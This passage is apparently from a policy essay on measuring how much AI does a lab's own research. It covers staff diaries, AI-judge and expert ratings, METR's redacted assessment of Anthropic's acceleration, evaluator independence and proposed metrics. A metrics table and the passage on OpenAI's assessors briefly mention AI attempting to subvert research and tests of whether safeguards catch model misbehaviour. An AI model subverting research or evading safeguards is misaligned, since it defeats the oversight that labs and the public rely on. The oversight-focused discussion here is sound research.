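| Blind expert review | Has two experts rate each of 400 tasks | How far the AI judge and the staff are wrong about who led |
| Indirect module | Asks one crosswise question | Whether pressure from others is distorting the diaries |

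With 13 weeks in a quarter, about 62 people fill in a diary each week, and nobody has to do it more than once. If 85% reply and each lists ten tasks, the lab gets 680 diaries and 6,800 tasks. It can compare the logs of the 120 people who didn't reply with those of the people who did. If light users were less likely to reply, it can give more weight to the ones who did. The hours are useful in themselves, since Chan and colleagues list researchers' time allocation among the metrics they want companies to track. For the index, though, the lab keeps the weights from an early round.

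The lab tells all staff in the survey's introduction that reviewers will compare one diary in ten with the logs, and it reminds a random half of them on each day's form. The lab would probably detect the reminder's effect if it changed the AL4 share by 5 points or more. An agent that appears in the logs but not in the diary suggests forgetting or concealment, while one that appears only in the diary suggests that someone used a tool the lab doesn't record.

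The AI judge rates all 6,800 tasks. For the expert review, the lab picks one task from each of 400 people, favouring longer tasks because they count for more in the total. The experts work in other teams and see the session transcripts and the code history, but not the diary, the judge's rating, each other's ratings or any Slack messages. If each rating takes half an hour, 800 ratings (two per task) take ten working weeks, or about 0.1% of the staff's time in the quarter. The lab then uses the experts' ratings to correct the judge's average. If the judge and the experts disagree on 15% of tasks, the standard error of the corrected average is a little over 2 points, so two quarters must differ by about 6 points before the lab can be confident that anything has changed.

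The indirect module estimates the share of respondents who were pressed to report more or less AI use than they thought was accurate. With 680 answers and a true rate of 10%, the crosswise estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If a tenth of staff answered carelessly, the estimate would rise to 14%. The lab should therefore treat the estimate as a warning only if it exceeds about 20%, and should never use it to adjust the main figure.

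The sources will sometimes disagree, and people can read mixed evidence in several ways. In METR's October assessment of Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together. The lab should write down what it will do before it sees any results:

- If the diaries and the experts differ by less than 5 points on the 400 tasks, publish the expert-corrected figure with its range.
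- If they differ by more, publish the same figure, print the diary figure beside it, and look for the cause in the log matching and the reminder test.
- If the logs are missing agents that staff and experts both describe, fix the logging and mark the quarter's figure as provisional.
- If the indirect module gives a warning, don't use the diaries as support for the main figure.

Suppose the diaries put 33% of the work at AL4, the judge puts 31% there, and the corrected figure is 24%. The lab publishes 24%, with a range of about 20% to 28%, and lists the other two figures. The diaries and the judge may both depend on the same messages, so the lab doesn't average the three figures or let the two higher ones override the experts.

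The experts may also disagree with each other. If they give different answers about AL4 on more than a fifth of the tasks, the definition is too vague to support a single number. The lab should then publish two figures, one that counts a task only if both experts say AI led it and one that counts it if either does. If the figures are 17% and 38%, for example, readers can see how much the result depends on what "led" means.

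## Who runs the measurement and who sees the data

The protocol for 800 staff depends on a lab being willing to run it and publish the results. A lab can survey itself, outsiders can question its staff without its help, or outsiders can work inside it with access to its records. The choice affects how honestly staff answer, whom the survey can reach (its sampling frame), what the surveyor can check, and who decides what to publish.

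| | Lab surveys itself | Outsiders survey staff without the lab | Outsiders work inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Staff may want to please their employer | Staff can criticise freely but may have to keep secrets | Depends on whether staff trust the outsiders |
| Sampling frame | Full staff list | People the outsiders can find and persuade | Full list, if the lab shares it |
| Records | All of them | Public ones | Those the lab agrees to show |
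| Publication | Lab decides | Outsiders decide | Outsiders draw the conclusions; the lab may remove evidence |

### What a lab can leave out

A lab that measures itself has the best data but also the most freedom to summarise it selectively. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

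The public statement was equally consistent with 1.97 and 1.3. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. As with the 16-person survey, outsiders learned of the problem only because Anthropic had shown METR unpublished material.

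### Interviewing researchers from outside

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger approached researchers individually. In August and September 2025 they invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven of the 25 through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through their own contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. Seven interviewees worked at a frontier lab at the time and four used to work at one. The rest came from universities, other companies and non-profits.

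Participants could skip questions and review their quotes before publication. The researchers also replaced participants' names and described their affiliations in general terms. These steps probably encouraged people to speak frankly, though the review also allowed them to withdraw their frankest remarks.

Twenty of the 25 participants (80%) named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. If they were a random sample, the standard error would be 8 percentage points. But 157 of the 182 people invited didn't take part, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 11% to 97%. People who agree to spend an hour discussing the automation of AI research have probably thought about it more than their colleagues. METR's larger survey of technical workers had the same weakness.

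Interviews are better at finding out why people expect something. Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twelve interviews included the argument that releasing such a model would help competitors, and ten included the argument that labs would want the computing power for their own research. This may be a reason for survey designers to ask staff which models they used, including unreleased ones.

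But the interviews can't show how much of a lab's research AI does. Seven current employees spread over several labs can't represent any of them, and the interviewers had no logs to check the answers against. To avoid steering the conversation, Field and colleagues defined AI for automating R&D broadly, as systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. Both a coding assistant and a system that runs a whole project could meet that definition.

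### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the main example of outsiders working inside a lab. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined internal data and held about 15 interviews from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic supplied measurements from the main stages of training, figures for computing power and staffing, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

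METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through the work, before METR had reached a conclusion on the subject, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate of Anthropic's benchmark index, a version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks.

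The 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 for that rise covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores did understate Anthropic's progress, part of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

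METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The 80% is a share of the extra progress, not of the work. At twice the old rate, a lab makes one extra year of progress per year, and AI would account for 0.8 of that extra year. If the true rate were 1.3 times the old one, AI would account for only 0.24 of a year. If the true rate were 3 times the old one, AI would account for 1.6 years. So even if the 80% were exactly right, AI's contribution would be uncertain by a factor of more than six.

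METR also saw the source of the twelvefold gain that staff informally report, which was Slack polls where people voted with emoji. METR treated the figure as very loose evidence. Slack normally shows who chose which emoji, so these answers were probably less private than those on the named form Anthropic used in 2025. Early votes could also have influenced later ones.

### The evidence readers can't check

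Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the benchmark trend but not the evidence METR found most persuasive, and METR acknowledges that they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

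Anthropic says the redacted details could help other developers speed up, which is plausible, but only someone who has seen them can judge whether they all needed to be secret. When the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report, even to the committee. In the letter, White broadly accepts METR's conclusions and concedes that the redactions make them hard to verify. Anthropic's agreement adds little independent support, because both organisations worked from the same records.

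Supporters of the conclusion mostly haven't seen the hidden evidence either. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argues that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Her estimate that researchers must be working about ten times faster has three steps:

1. If computing power grows as before, improvements in training methods must arrive two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
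2. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. As the easier discoveries run out, keeping up the pace takes still more.

The second step is especially uncertain, since nobody has measured how much experiments depend on each input.

Mowshowitz also accepts the doubling. He concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. He adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they expected to.

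More cautious readers question how far the result extends. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Brinsa points out that an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping. These objections don't rule out a doubling on benchmarks, but they weaken the inference from benchmarks to research as a whole.

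One objection to relying on such reports at all is that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to depend on opaque judgement, as Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* six weeks before endorsing METR's conclusion. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted. An outside assessment of this kind can warn the public that something has changed, but other researchers can't correct its method if they can't see the data.

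### Independence from the lab

METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. METR has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

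Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in a lab they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But an organisation that specialises in this work needs labs to give it access, so it depends on their goodwill even if it takes no money from them. A fixed term of access, which a lab couldn't shorten after an unwelcome finding, would reduce that dependence.

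### Which metrics, and for whom

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI R&D and its effects, and recommend different ones to different organisations.

| Who | Task | Suggested starting points |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Compare automation of safety and capabilities research | Benchmarks of AI R&D tasks; staff surveys |
| Companies | Track effects on human oversight | AI use in high-stakes decisions; researchers' time; lists of what AI may do without approval |
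| Companies | Track how much AI R&D is automated | Number of researchers; uses of computing power; computing's share of R&D spending |
| Governments | Set up confidential reporting, perhaps of industry totals | High-stakes decisions; attempts by AI to subvert research; uses and share of computing power |
| Third parties | Make estimates from public sources | Uses of computing power; number of researchers |
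| Third parties | Build tools and design surveys | Time-tracking software; questions on productivity and high-stakes decisions |

The remaining metrics include trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams, and reviews of how often AI-generated work turns out to have defects.

Two of the 14 are staff surveys. In one, researchers report how they use AI and how much more productive it makes them at each kind of task, so a company could compare its safety and training teams. In the other, staff report how AI contributed to choosing research priorities, starting training runs or releasing models. Companies would run this second survey each time they made such a decision, while people still remembered what happened. It would cover decisions that telemetry misses, but someone still has to write and test the questions.

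The spending and staffing metrics need more interpretation. If a lab spends $8 billion on computing power and $2 billion on researchers, computing is 80% of the total. Doubling the computing budget for a larger training run would raise that share to 89%, even if AI did no more of the work. A drop in the number of researchers might indicate automation, but a lab could also automate heavily while hiring, as Anthropic may have done.

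### Promises and legal duties

In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman supported giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, which will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

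OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. The first assessments cover whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would catch the misbehavior, not how much research AI does.

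Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. If the same rule applied to a survey of OpenAI's staff, answers that no other record supports could go unpublished.

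These commitments are voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. As enacted, it doesn't require them to report the share of their research done by AI. The act protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but an employee who tells a surveyor that agents run most of their experiments isn't reporting a danger.

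### Confidential answers and common definitions

An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement may not know whether she is allowed to tell a surveyor how much of her work AI does. Those who worry most about this will drop out or give vague answers, and they may be the people working on the most automated projects. A lab could solve this by giving staff written permission to answer a published list of questions from a named surveyor.

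Staff need protection from their employer too. Even if the surveyor withholds totals for small teams, readers can sometimes work them out by subtracting one published total from another. Suppose a surveyor reports that 31 of a department's 60 researchers merged code they hadn't read, and that 28 of the 57 who aren't managers did. Both groups are large, but subtracting shows that all three managers did it. The surveyor therefore has to check whether any combination of published totals, including those from earlier rounds, exposes a small group.

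Industry totals can expose labs in the same way. If three labs of equal size report an average of 30%, a lab whose own figure is 20% can calculate that the other two average 35%. With only two labs, each can calculate the other's exact figure. A government could publish a rounded range and keep the individual figures confidential.

Any such total also requires labs to measure the same thing. Nobody can average Anthropic's share of tasks that AI leads with OpenAI's agent-workdays per researcher. Labs would need the same task list, automation levels, weights and definition of research staff. Even then, their AI judges might apply the levels differently. An outside assessor could test this by having each lab's judge rate the same few hundred work records. If one judge rated 30% of them AL4 and another rated 20% AL4, a ten-point gap between the labs' published figures could come entirely from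 the judges. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could run this test if they let it.
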